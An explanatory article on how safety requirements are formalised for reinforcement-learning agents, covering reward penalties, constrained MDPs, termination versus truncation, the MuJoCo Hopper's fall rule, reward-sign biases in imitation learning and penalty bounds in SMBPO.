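# How Safety Requirements Are Specified for Reinforcement-Learning Agents

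## What a safety specification is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. Engineers use the method to train walking robots, game players and control systems, mostly in simulators, where a crash does no damage. In the standard form of the method, the reward is the designer's only way to tell the agent what the task is. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that maximising reward does not by itself account for whether the steps along the way are safe. A designer who wants the agent to avoid something therefore has to write that into the task. The safety specification is the part of the task definition that formally states what the agent must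 avoid or limit.

The definitions all use the same example, a warehouse robot that carries parcels from the shelves to a loading bay and must not hit the people who work there.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s, which for the robot might consist of its position and speed, the parcel on board, and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. The agent picks an action a, such as a torque for each wheel. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and gives a reward, which here is 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, π, and training adjusts this policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one shift.

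What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow a given step t:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a parcel that arrives 100 steps later than another adds about 37 per cent as much to the return. Because both the environment and the policy involve chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return J(π), the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce.

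The robot's state includes people, but J(π) so far has no term for them. If the quickest route to the loading bay runs through a crowd and collisions do not slow the robot much, the optimal policy is to drive through the crowd.

### Three ways to write "do not hit people"

Suppose that once per shift the robot can take a short cut through the packing area. Leaving aside any consequence of contact, the short cut raises the expected return by 0.5. It also brings a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a worker. (The figures are invented, but they make the differences easy to see.)

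The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the robot touches a person. The short cut then lowers the reward by 0.01 × p on average, so the robot will avoid it only if p is greater than 50. With a penalty of 10, ten times the reward for a parcel, the robot would still take the short cut every time. To choose p well, the designer would have to know in advance how likely a collision is and how much reward the short cut adds. This is one reason Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping safety requirements out of the reward.

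The designer can instead leave the reward alone and add a separate cost with a limit. This takes three definitions. To begin with, the designer must say which states count as violations. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) does it with constraint functions, each of which is positive exactly when the state breaks a requirement. If the designer treats anything closer than 10 centimetres as contact, then g(s) can be 0.1 minus the distance in metres to the nearest person, and the unsafe-state set is

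U = {s : g(s) > 0}.

When there are several requirements, a state belongs to U if it breaks any of them. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) defines an unsafe state in the same way. Whether a state belongs to U depends only on the present moment. For example, a robot moving at 3 metres per second towards a worker who is standing still one metre away is outside U, even if it can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared and so needs 2.25 metres to stop.

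The indicator function turns the set into a number at each step:

𝟙(s ∈ U) = 1 if s is in U, and 0 otherwise.

Used as a cost, it charges 1 for every step with a violation. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) then puts a limit on the total:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected total cost over an episode, with or without discounting, and d is the cost budget that the designer sets. A CMDP can carry several costs, each with its own budget.

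In the example, if a contact lasts one step and costs are undiscounted, the short cut has an expected cost of 0.01. A budget of 0.005 rules out taking it every shift, but it allows a policy that tosses a coin at the start of each shift and takes the short cut on heads, because the budget applies to an average. Only a budget of zero excludes the short cut completely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the limit on expected cost as one of seven common forms of constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard one, alongside a stricter constraint that requires the agent to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with at least a chosen probability.

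The last method is termination on contact, which ends the shift when the robot touches someone. The designer sets neither a penalty nor a budget, but the robot loses the reward it would have collected in the rest of the shift. If that reward is 5, the short cut loses 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 on average and gains 0.5, so the robot takes it. Termination therefore acts as a penalty whose size depends on the remaining reward, so a designer who changes the reward for parcels also changes the penalty for touching someone, perhaps without noticing.

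### Termination and truncation

Episodes also end when time runs out. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases in *Gymnasium*, their paper on a widely used software library for building such tasks. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, such as a success or a failure. Truncation stops an episode that could have continued, at a time limit somebody chose. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, reported both through a single "done" signal, which caused errors in a good deal of learning code.

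To see why, one needs to know how these algorithms look ahead. Most of them keep an estimate v(s) of the value of each state, meaning the expected return from that state onwards. After a step that yields reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target y. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for tasks that have no natural time limit:

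y = r if the episode terminated at s′,
y = r + γv(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out.

Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. Suppose the warehouse simulator stops after 1,000 steps, while the robot is rolling down an empty aisle with r = 0, v(s′) = 5 and γ = 0.99. The correct target is r + γv(s′) = 4.95, but code that treats the time limit as termination uses 0. When the robot passes through the same spot with time left, the target is 4.95, so the estimate settles between 0 and 4.95 instead of at the correct value.

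The error changes the agent's behaviour as well as its estimates. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, in episodes of 300 steps. When they treated the time limit as a real end and told the agent how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance. They called this a "photo finish", and the robot would have fallen had the simulation continued. To train an agent to keep moving indefinitely, they instead bootstrapped at the time limit. That agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Towers and colleagues give the similar example of a racing car whose race terminates after the final lap, so that the agent loses no reward even if the car is certain to crash just past the finishing line. A warehouse robot trained that way could end its shift moving at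 full speed a metre from a worker.

The opposite mistake matters more for safety. If the designer codes contact with a person as truncation, the algorithm fills in an estimate of the reward that would have followed had the shift continued, so the contact lowers the robot's total reward little or not at all. The episode still stops, so anyone watching the simulator would think the requirement was in force. The mistake is easy to make. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, the library maintainers' guidance, gives a robot falling down as an example of termination and a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. Truncation is sensible if the boundary is only the edge of the simulated floor, but if there is a stairwell beyond it, the designer needs to use termination.

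The same guidance treats a time limit as termination when the limit is part of the task, as in a fixed-length race. This fits the definition by state if the agent can observe the time remaining, because that time is then part of the state.

### Intention, specification and compliance

The question "Is the robot safe?" can be about what the designer wants to prevent, what the specification forbids, or whether the trained agent satisfies the specification. Researchers at DeepMind drew a similar distinction in 2018. According to Analytics India Magazine, they separated the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour").

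In the warehouse, the designer intends that nobody gets hurt, but the specification covers only U, the set of states in which the robot is within 10 centimetres of a person. If the robot clips a stack of pallets and it topples onto a worker five metres away, the worker is injured but the cost is zero, because the state never enters U. If a worker leans on the parked robot to read its label, the cost rises by 1 at every step although nobody is harmed. Both cases are specification gaps, which are differences between the formal statement and the intended safety, and further training will not close them. A robot that runs into people despite the specification has a compliance fault, and a better algorithm or longer training may help with that.

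Ray and colleagues address this objection to their own proposal. Critics say that a badly designed cost function can still produce an unsafe agent, so constraints only move the problem of stating what one wants. Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule like "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next more easily than a reward does. That may well be right, but it is an argument about how to get better specifications and does not show that any particular specification is adequate.

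The budget can also create a gap between the specification and the real aim. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive budget for things like battery use or wear, but consider it misaligned for robots working near people because it permits some collisions by design.

Showing that an agent meets a safety specification requires separate evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) distinguishes the safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, from the verifier, which checks whether a system meets it. Most work in simulated control has no such verifier and relies on test episodes, which can miss rare failures. For example, a robot that hits someone in 1 per cent of its shifts has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 test shifts without hitting anyone.

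Safety specifications also differ in when the agent has to comply. The constraint in a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but it doesn't restrict the worse policies that the agent tries before finding one. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), many methods can commit significant violations during training, particularly when the agent explores unfamiliar states or actions. Whether this matters depends on where training takes place. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume a simulator or a controlled setting and judge only the final policy. Ray and colleagues expect that simulators will prove inadequate for work around humans and that training will move into the real world, so they also count the costs incurred during training. Two warehouse robots with identical final policies would be equally safe by the standard of Wagner and colleagues,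 even if one had hit 4,000 simulated workers during training and the other 40.

### Safety as the ability to return

Not everyone has defined safety through forbidden states or limited costs. Some researchers have tied it to human preferences, to side effects, or to low variance in the return. An influential older proposal came from Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, who were thinking of a robot helicopter that learns to fly and cannot recover by itself from a crash. They call a policy δ-safe if, were one to interrupt it at some recall time T, there would be another policy that takes the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ:

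P(the agent gets back to s₀ from the state at time T) ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, and the agent must use a single return policy for all the possibilities. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can handle.

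Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against lists of safe states. In a small MDP they constructed, a safe policy and an unsafe one both take the same action in the same state. The policies differ in what they do afterwards and how often. Banning that state would rule out the safe policy, but permitting it would not rule out the unsafe one. They conclude that safety is a property of policies.

Ray and colleagues accept returnability as a good rule of thumb for some robots, but reject it as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, the warehouse robot's job is to load parcels onto lorries, but once a lorry has left, the robot cannot restore the earlier state. The designer could permit deliveries by leaving parcels out of the description of the home state, but what counts as safe would then depend on what the description includes.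 If it covers only the robot's own position and battery, a robot that knocks a worker down and then returns to its charging station would count as safe.

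## Ending the episode when a simulated robot falls

The Hopper, the one-legged robot that dived for extra distance at the end of its episodes, normally trains under a simple safety rule that ends the episode if it falls. It is simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Other robots in the Farama Foundation's set of MuJoCo tasks, such as the two-legged Walker2d, have the same kind of rule. The foundation estimates that researchers have used these tasks in hundreds if not thousands of papers.

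### What counts as a fall

The Hopper is a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. At each step, which lasts 0.008 seconds, the agent chooses a torque between −1 and 1 for each of its three hinges. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the current version (v5), defines the robot as healthy while all of these conditions hold:

z > 0.7, where z is the height of the torso in metres,
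−0.2 < θ < 0.2, where θ is the angle of the torso in radians,
−100 < xᵢ < 100, for every other angle and velocity xᵢ in the observation.

By default, the first state that breaks any of them terminates the episode. A robot that stays healthy carries on until truncation at 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds of simulated time. The unhealthy states are therefore the unsafe-state set U of this task. The reward at each step is

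r = h + v − 0.001‖a‖²,

where h is a bonus of 1 if the robot is healthy and 0 otherwise, v is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques.

The angle limit is tight. It is 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees, so a lean of 12 degrees ends the episode even if the foot is well placed to catch the robot. The height limit can also end an episode when the robot hasn't fallen. The torso starts at about 1.25 metres, and a deep crouch that lowers it to 0.69 metres counts as a fall. The Farama Foundation writes only that a low torso "usually" means the robot has fallen.

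One could defend a tight limit as a rough guess at the point where recovery becomes impossible. The guess is rough because the condition ignores how fast the angle is changing. A Hopper leaning 0.15 radians and pitching over at 5 radians per second counts as healthy, although at that rate it will cross the limit within two steps, while one leaning 0.21 radians and swinging back upright counts as unhealthy. The first robot is probably in an irrecoverable state, which is not yet a violation but will lead to one whatever actions the agent takes.

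The omissions would matter more for a real machine. Neither the conditions nor the reward measures how hard the foot hits the ground. The conditions set no upper limit on height and count speeds up to 100 metres per second as healthy. A Hopper that drops from 5 metres lands at about 10 metres per second, and it stays healthy if it lands upright and keeps its torso above 0.7 metres. It would have to fall about 500 metres to exceed the speed limit. The penalty for straining the motors is also small. Full torque on all three hinges subtracts 0.003 from the reward per step, or 3 points over an episode in which the bonus alone adds 1,000. If the designer also wants to prevent cracked joints and burnt-out motors, the specification is incomplete.

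The Farama Foundation says that the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic, so it may be unfair to criticize the Hopper for this. But the foundation's announcement of v5 also shows users how to load models of real robots, where the same rule applies with different numbers. The healthy height range is 0.48 to 0.68 metres for the four-legged ANYmal, 0.195 to 0.75 for the smaller Go1, and 0.275 to 0.5 for the humanoid OP3. In the OP3 example, the foundation sets the penalties on torque and contact to zero for prototyping, so a model of a real robot can begin training with a rule against falling but no penalty for slamming its feet down.

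### What the agent loses by falling

As with the warehouse robot, termination costs the agent only the rewards it would have gone on to collect. If those are negative, ending the episode is a gain. Suppose that every step gives the same reward r. Then

carrying on for ever is worth r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ),
falling at once is worth r.

If the reward r is −0.1 per step, perhaps because the designer penalizes energy use, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying upright forever gives a discounted return of −10, while falling immediately gives −0.1. The optimal policy for the task as written is therefore to fall immediately.

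The bonus is meant to keep the agent from preferring to fall. With 1 added to every healthy step, carrying on is worth 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, while falling at once is still worth −0.1 because the unhealthy step earns no bonus. In this example, any bonus above 0.099 would make carrying on the better choice. The Hopper also needs a bonus, because standing still earns no forward reward and takes some torque, which is slightly penalized. Without the bonus, each step upright would therefore earn a slightly negative reward. Hopping forward would earn enough to make survival worthwhile, but an untrained agent cannot hop.

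The bonus also rewards standing still, which earns about 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The task counts as solved at a return of 3,800, its reward threshold. To reach it, the Hopper must average 2.8 metres per second for the full 8 seconds. An agent halfway through training might hop at 2 metres per second and fall after 200 steps, earning 600, which is less than it would earn by standing still.

Even a generous bonus does not make the agent avoid falls at any price. Suppose that one gait moves at 2 metres per second and never falls, while another moves at 3 metres per second and falls with probability 0.003 at each step, or once every 2.7 seconds on average. Leaving out the small torque cost and the detail of the final step, and bootstrapping at the time limit, the two gaits are worth

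steady gait: 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300,
fast gait: 4 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.997) ≈ 308.

The agent chooses the gait that ends in a fall. With γ = 0.99, a fall loses the agent roughly the next hundred steps' worth of reward, however long the episode could have continued. Researchers usually report the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps, which is 3,000 for the steady gait and about 1,270 for the other. With γ = 0.999, the agent would choose the steady gait. The discount factor therefore affects how much falling the agent will accept, though the designer may well have chosen it to make learning stable. To make a fall reduce the reward by a known amount, a designer can add a fixed penalty for entering an unsafe state.

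### A theorem about agents and death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general result about the sign of the reward for AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an intelligent agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. They define death as the point when the environment stops sending the agent observations and rewards. They show that, for any policy, death has the same value as entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. The task designer doesn't have to specify this zero, because after death there are no more rewards to add up.

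Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about a version of the agent that knows its environment from the start. Both use the fact that death has a value of 0. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. This proof assumes that at least one action has a value other than 0, which must then be positive and therefore higher than the value of death. If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one exists, because every alternative has a value below 0.

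Adding a constant to the reward changes the agent's behaviour if the agent can die. In the standard setting, where the environment never stops, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. When the agent can die, the constant applies only to the steps it lives through, and the reward after death stays at zero. Moving the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. The Hopper's bonus is a constant of this kind. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice.

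The theorems cover only certain and immediate death, not gambles like the fast gait, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. In a terminating reinforcement-learning task, though, the value after termination is zero by construction, since the learning target on termination is r alone. Martin and colleagues also suggest that the effect could be useful, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it was able to, before it became a danger to people. They concede that a suicidal agent would pose a risk of its own.

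They also show that AIXI, which has one life and learns only from what it survives, becomes more convinced that its environment is safe as it survives more risks. The Hopper avoids this problem because the simulator starts a new episode after every fall and the algorithm keeps the data. Termination can teach the agent to stay upright only if the agent falls, usually many times. These falls do no damage in a simulator, but they can break a physical robot.

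### Imitation learning and the sign of the reward

In the Hopper, the designer sets the bonus and can see its sign. In imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, the sign of the reward can depend on a detail of the algorithm. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes two common ways to turn D into a reward: −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

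The positive version of the reward creates survival bias. Suppose the agent is one step from finishing its task, and an idealised discriminator gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. Finishing earns R and ends the episode. Alternating for ever between a wrong move and a right one earns 0, R, 0, R, with a discounted total of γR / (1 − γ²), or about 50R at γ = 0.99. The agent earns more by delaying than by finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618, and most designers use a value close to 1.

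The negative version creates termination bias, as in the example with −0.1 per step. Jena and colleagues tested for this in small grid worlds by fixing D at 0.5, so that every step earned the same negative reward and the agent received no information about the expert. In the simpler grids, the agent still learned to reach the goal, because that was the only way to end the episode. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have wrongly concluded that the imitation was working.

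For the Hopper the effects are reversed. Most of the task is staying in the episode, so a positive reward helps the agent even if it has learned nothing from the expert, and a negative reward pushes it to fall. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two very small tasks to expose this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the task EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. They trained three implementations of GAIL 15 times each per task. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. All three are nominally the same algorithm, so a comparison on the Hopper alone could easily favour an implementation because of the sign of its reward rather than what it learned from the expert.

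Jena and colleagues propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. They also tested tasks that can end in more than one way, such as crossing a room where the episode stops both at the goal and on contact with lava. On these tasks, the negative reward led to poor policies, and so did Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an earlier remedy that learns a value for the end state instead of leaving it at zero. Their proposed reward did better, though they averaged over only three training runs. The problem also arises outside imitation learning, because the future reward after termination is zero whether the agent succeeded or failed. The designer has to distinguish the two outcomes in the reward. The Hopper avoids this only because its episodes have no successful ending.

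Termination can also fail to deter when rewards are rare. If the only reward is at the goal and the agent has never found it, the agent estimates that staying alive and dying are both worth 0. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated walking task of this kind in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. They trained a memory network on a small set of image sequences of dangerous behaviour, then gave the agent an extra signal that discouraged it whenever its situation resembled them. They report that it learned to avoid the terminal states. However, the designer has to supply the examples of danger, which a termination rule alone does not require.

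### Keeping useless data out of training

Engineers also end episodes at a fall to help the agent learn, which has little to do with safety. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy short clips of human movement, from walking to backflips. They ended an episode when a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground, and the character earned nothing for the rest of it. Because the reward for matching the clip is always positive, this works as a penalty. They also describe early termination as a way of selecting data. A character that falls in the middle of a backflip has little chance of resuming the movement, and early in training it falls constantly. Without early termination, much of the early data would come from characters on the ground.

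Without early termination, episodes lasted 20 seconds at 30 decisions per second, or 600 steps. A character that fell after one second would contribute 30 steps of attempted backflip and 570 steps of floundering on the floor. The network would use much of its capacity on states irrelevant to the task.

Peng and colleagues trained characters with and without early termination, in both cases starting training episodes at random points in the clip. They then scored the final policies from 0 to 1, with early termination off and a fixed starting position so that both groups faced the same conditions.

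| Skill | Trained with early termination | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, the acrobatic skills lost more than half their score and walking lost almost nothing. Most of the figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour across repeated runs. The gaps for the acrobatic skills are too large to attribute confidently to chance. The comparison does not show which function of early termination caused them, because switching it off removes both the penalty for falling and the filter that keeps data from after a fall out of training. The penalty probably accounts for part of the difference. Peng and colleagues found that, without termination, characters fell over and then mimed the movement on the ground, where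 many of the joint angles that earn reward are just as easy to match. Letting the simulation continue after a fall with the reward fixed at zero would separate the two functions, since it would keep the penalty and remove the filter.

The two purposes call for different thresholds. The filter should end the episode once the data stop being useful, perhaps at a lean of 12 degrees, while a safety rule should end it where harm begins. The filter also discards experience that a safety-minded designer would want. The Hopper never experiences what follows a fall, so it cannot learn to get up. It also has no reason to fall gently when it can no longer avoid falling, because it loses the same future reward whether it crumples slowly or hits the floor at full speed. Getting up can be learned. Peng and colleagues trained separate policies to rise from a face-down and a face-up position, which scored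 0.885 and 0.838, and a combined controller switched to the right one after a fall. Some later methods relax the rule by ending the episode only with a certain probability.

### Errors in the code and the documentation

The rule fits in a few lines, but people have still made mistakes with it. Before v5, the Hopper received its bonus on every step, including the unhealthy one, although the Farama Foundation's documentation described the bonus as conditional on health. Under the default settings the episode ends on the first unhealthy step, so the error added one point per fall. In the example with −0.1 per step, it raises the value of falling at once from −0.1 to 0.9, which is still far below 90, so the best policy stays the same. The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports that agents learn faster since the correction, though its announcement gives no figure. A plausible reason is that the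 step on which the robot fell used to earn as much as the good steps before it, so the agent could recognise a fall only from the loss of later rewards.

A more serious error affected the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. Unlike the Hopper, these robots have a penalty for contact forces in their reward, which is the nearest thing in the set to a rule against damaging impacts. In the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users found that the forces were always zero in versions 2 and 3 of the Ant, and in the Humanoid when it ran on MuJoCo 2.0. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, took 10 million random steps and found only zeros in the 84 values that should have recorded contact. The robots therefore received no penalty for hard impacts. The forces were not zero under older releases of the simulator, so two researchers could train the same robot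 on different rewards without knowing it.

The Farama Foundation says that v5 calculates the contact cost correctly. The Foundation also corrected the reward breakdown that the software gives researchers, where the torque cost entry had sometimes contained the contact cost instead. This error could have misled anyone who used the breakdown to check whether the contact cost was working.

In between, version 4 had repaired the Ant's contact forces but left them off by default, because the robot had seemed to perform worse with them in a comparison the maintainers ran. A later bug report, reposted by Lightrun as *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, pointed out that the comparison had used two different reward functions. With the forces on, the reward included a penalty for contact forces, so a robot could score lower while moving in exactly the same way. In December 2022 a maintainer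 agreed that the original justification was wrong. He still saw no harm in making the forces optional, because agents had learned successfully without them. But those agents had earned a high return under a reward that did not penalise impact, so their success does not show how hard they were hitting the ground.

*Hopper*, a documentation page for the predecessor library, Gym, listed the health conditions in reverse. According to the page, the episode ended if the torso rose above 0.7 metres ("hopper has hopped too high") or if its angle was less than 0.2 radians ("hopper has fallen down"). Under these rules, a Hopper that starts upright at 1.25 metres would break both conditions immediately, and only one that was lying down would count as healthy. The page also reversed the subtraction in the forward reward, so that moving forwards would earn a negative reward. The code had the inequalities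 right, so that mistake didn't affect any agents, but it could mislead people who read the page to find out what counted as a fall.

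## Naming a set of unsafe states and penalising entry

A designer who attaches a fixed penalty to a set of unsafe states must decide how large to make it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a penalty size that is sufficient under certain assumptions. They build it into a training method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), and try it on robots simulated in MuJoCo. The designer supplies only a test for whether a state is unsafe.

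### States from which a crash is unavoidable

Thomas and colleagues explain the idea with a car whose agent can only accelerate, brake or coast. Suppose the car has a top speed of 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian is standing in the road ahead. (The numbers are invented.) The car needs 20 / 5 = 4 seconds and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop from top speed. The engineer labels a state unsafe if the car is touching the pedestrian. A car 30 metres away at top speed is not labelled unsafe, but it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once.

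Like the toppling Hopper, the car is then in an irrecoverable state. Such a state is outside the unsafe-state set U, but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads into U. A state is safe if it is neither irrecoverable nor in U. At speed v, the car's state is irrecoverable if the pedestrian is closer than v²/10 metres, which is 40 metres at top speed and 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second. The engineer does not have to label these states, which would require knowing in advance how the car moves.

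The method assumes that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation fairly soon. There must be a number H* such that every sequence of actions from any irrecoverable state reaches U within H* steps. If the car's agent acts every 0.1 seconds, H* is about 40, because the longest possible delay before a collision is almost 4 seconds. This delay occurs when the car is travelling at top speed just under 40 metres from the pedestrian and brakes all the way.

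### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues change the task so that an agent that enters U stays there forever and receives −C at every step, whatever it does. Outside U, the rewards are unchanged and lie between r_min and r_max. They aim to choose C so that even the most rewarding route to a violation is worth less than the least rewarding safe behaviour.

At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action collects the maximum reward for H* steps and the penalty from then on:

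r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(H*−1)) − C(γ^H* + γ^(H*+1) + …) = [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ).

At worst, an agent that takes a safe action, and only safe actions afterwards, collects the minimum reward for ever:

r_min(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_min / (1 − γ).

The first total has to be smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H* < r_min,

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

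Suppose the car's reward at each step is its speed divided by 20, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Forty steps at full reward are worth 33.1, and the endless penalty that follows is worth −66.9C. The worst safe behaviour, staying parked for ever, is worth 0. The car therefore avoids every irrecoverable state if C > 33.1 / 66.9, or about 0.49. If H* were 10, the bound would be 0.11.

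Because the penalty of 0.49 continues for ever, it is worth 49 at the moment of the collision, about half as much as a lifetime of driving at full speed. The proof contains a small error. H* counts steps from the irrecoverable state, so the first total leaves out the step that leads into that state. With 41 steps the bound rises from 0.49 to 0.51, so a careful designer would add one to H*.

Underestimating H* matters more. If a designer took H* to be 10 and set C at 0.11, the best route to a collision would be worth about 26, compared with 0 for staying parked. The bound also depends on the length of a step. If the agent acts every 0.01 seconds, the same 4 seconds of braking take 400 steps, and with γ still at 0.99 the bound is about 55. For slow hazards the bound becomes too large to be useful. A car in a desert may run out of fuel two hours after it last had enough to reach a petrol station.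 Two hours is 72,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives a bound on C with more than 300 digits.

### Random events and inaccurate models

The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If there is any randomness, a penalty that meets the bound may be far too small. Suppose the car is approaching a parked van, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child will step out from behind it too late for the car to stop. A collision would reduce the agent's return by at most 100 in future reward and 49 in penalties, so the risk lowers its expected return by no more than 0.15. Slowing to 10 metres per second for one second lowers it by almost 5. The optimal policy is therefore to pass the van at full speed. Even if slowing down removed the risk entirely, C would have to be about 47 to make slowing down worthwhile.

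Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments in an appendix, but it does not work as written. The designer chooses a probability p, and the agent should avoid any action after which the chance of a violation is at least p even under the best possible policy. Thomas and colleagues assume that such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, and they derive two inequalities for the penalty C. With rewards between 0 and 1, one of them has a solution only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they also state that q cannot exceed p, so no penalty is large enough.

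The difficulty comes from discounting. However large C is, the agent rates a 0.95 per cent chance of an immediate crash as worse than a 1 per cent chance of a crash ten steps later. The extension could still work where the risks the designer accepts are much lower than those they reject.

A stricter approach is to rule out any avoidable chance of a violation, however small. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call a state potentially unsafe if no action in it can completely rule out reaching U later. They find these states by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the set consists of U itself. At each earlier step they add every state in which all the available actions have some chance of leading into the next step's set:

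U_h = U_(h+1) ∪ {s : every action in s can lead into U_(h+1)}.

The size of the chance makes no difference. If the car's brakes had a one-in-a-million chance of failing at any moment, any speed at which it could roll into the pedestrian would be potentially unsafe. Xiong and colleagues must assume that the starting state is not potentially unsafe, because otherwise no policy is acceptable. Their algorithm first treats every action as safe and learns from experience which ones are dangerous, so it commits violations early. They prove that the total number of violations grows more slowly than the number of steps.

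The agent in SMBPO has to learn a model of its environment. For their main theorem, Thomas and colleagues assume that the model predicts a set of possible next states, and they call it calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent then values each action as if the worst state in the set will occur. If any action still has a value of at least r_min / (1 − γ), the action with the highest value is safe.

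For example, if the car's true braking rate is 5 metres per second squared, a model with a range of 4 to 6 is calibrated. The agent plans for 4, so it starts to brake from top speed at 50 metres instead of 40. With an uncalibrated range of 5.5 to 6.5, the agent may plan for 5.5 and wait until the pedestrian is 36 metres away, and the car then hits them at about 6 metres per second. If the model's range is so wide that it includes complete brake failure, there may be no action in a moving car that meets the theorem's condition, and the guarantee then does not apply. Thomas and colleagues expect this in states far from those the agent has visited.

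### Experiments with four simulated robots

After the agent runs each episode, SMBPO retrains several neural networks on all the data so far to predict the next state. The networks then simulate ten steps forward from states the agent has visited. The policy learns from about 10 per cent real and 90 per cent simulated data, so the agent can learn from a simulated fall without having a real one. The algorithm calculates the penalty C from the bound, using the lowest and highest rewards it has observed.

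Unlike the theory, the practical version averages over the networks' predictions instead of planning for the worst case, which Thomas and colleagues found too cautious and harmful to exploration. Its ten-step horizon is also probably shorter than the theory requires for some of the robots. The Hopper acts every 0.008 seconds, so ten steps cover 0.08 seconds, but a torso in free fall takes about 42 steps to drop from its starting height of 1.25 metres to the limit of 0.7. The agent's value estimates can account for what happens after ten steps, but the proof does not cover this.

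Thomas and colleagues used four robots: the Hopper, the Ant, the Humanoid and the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner. For the first three, a violation was the usual fall condition. The half-cheetah normally has no such condition, so they added one and named the task Cheetah-no-flip. They also removed the bonus for staying healthy from the three tasks that had it, so the reward would not implicitly include the safety requirement.

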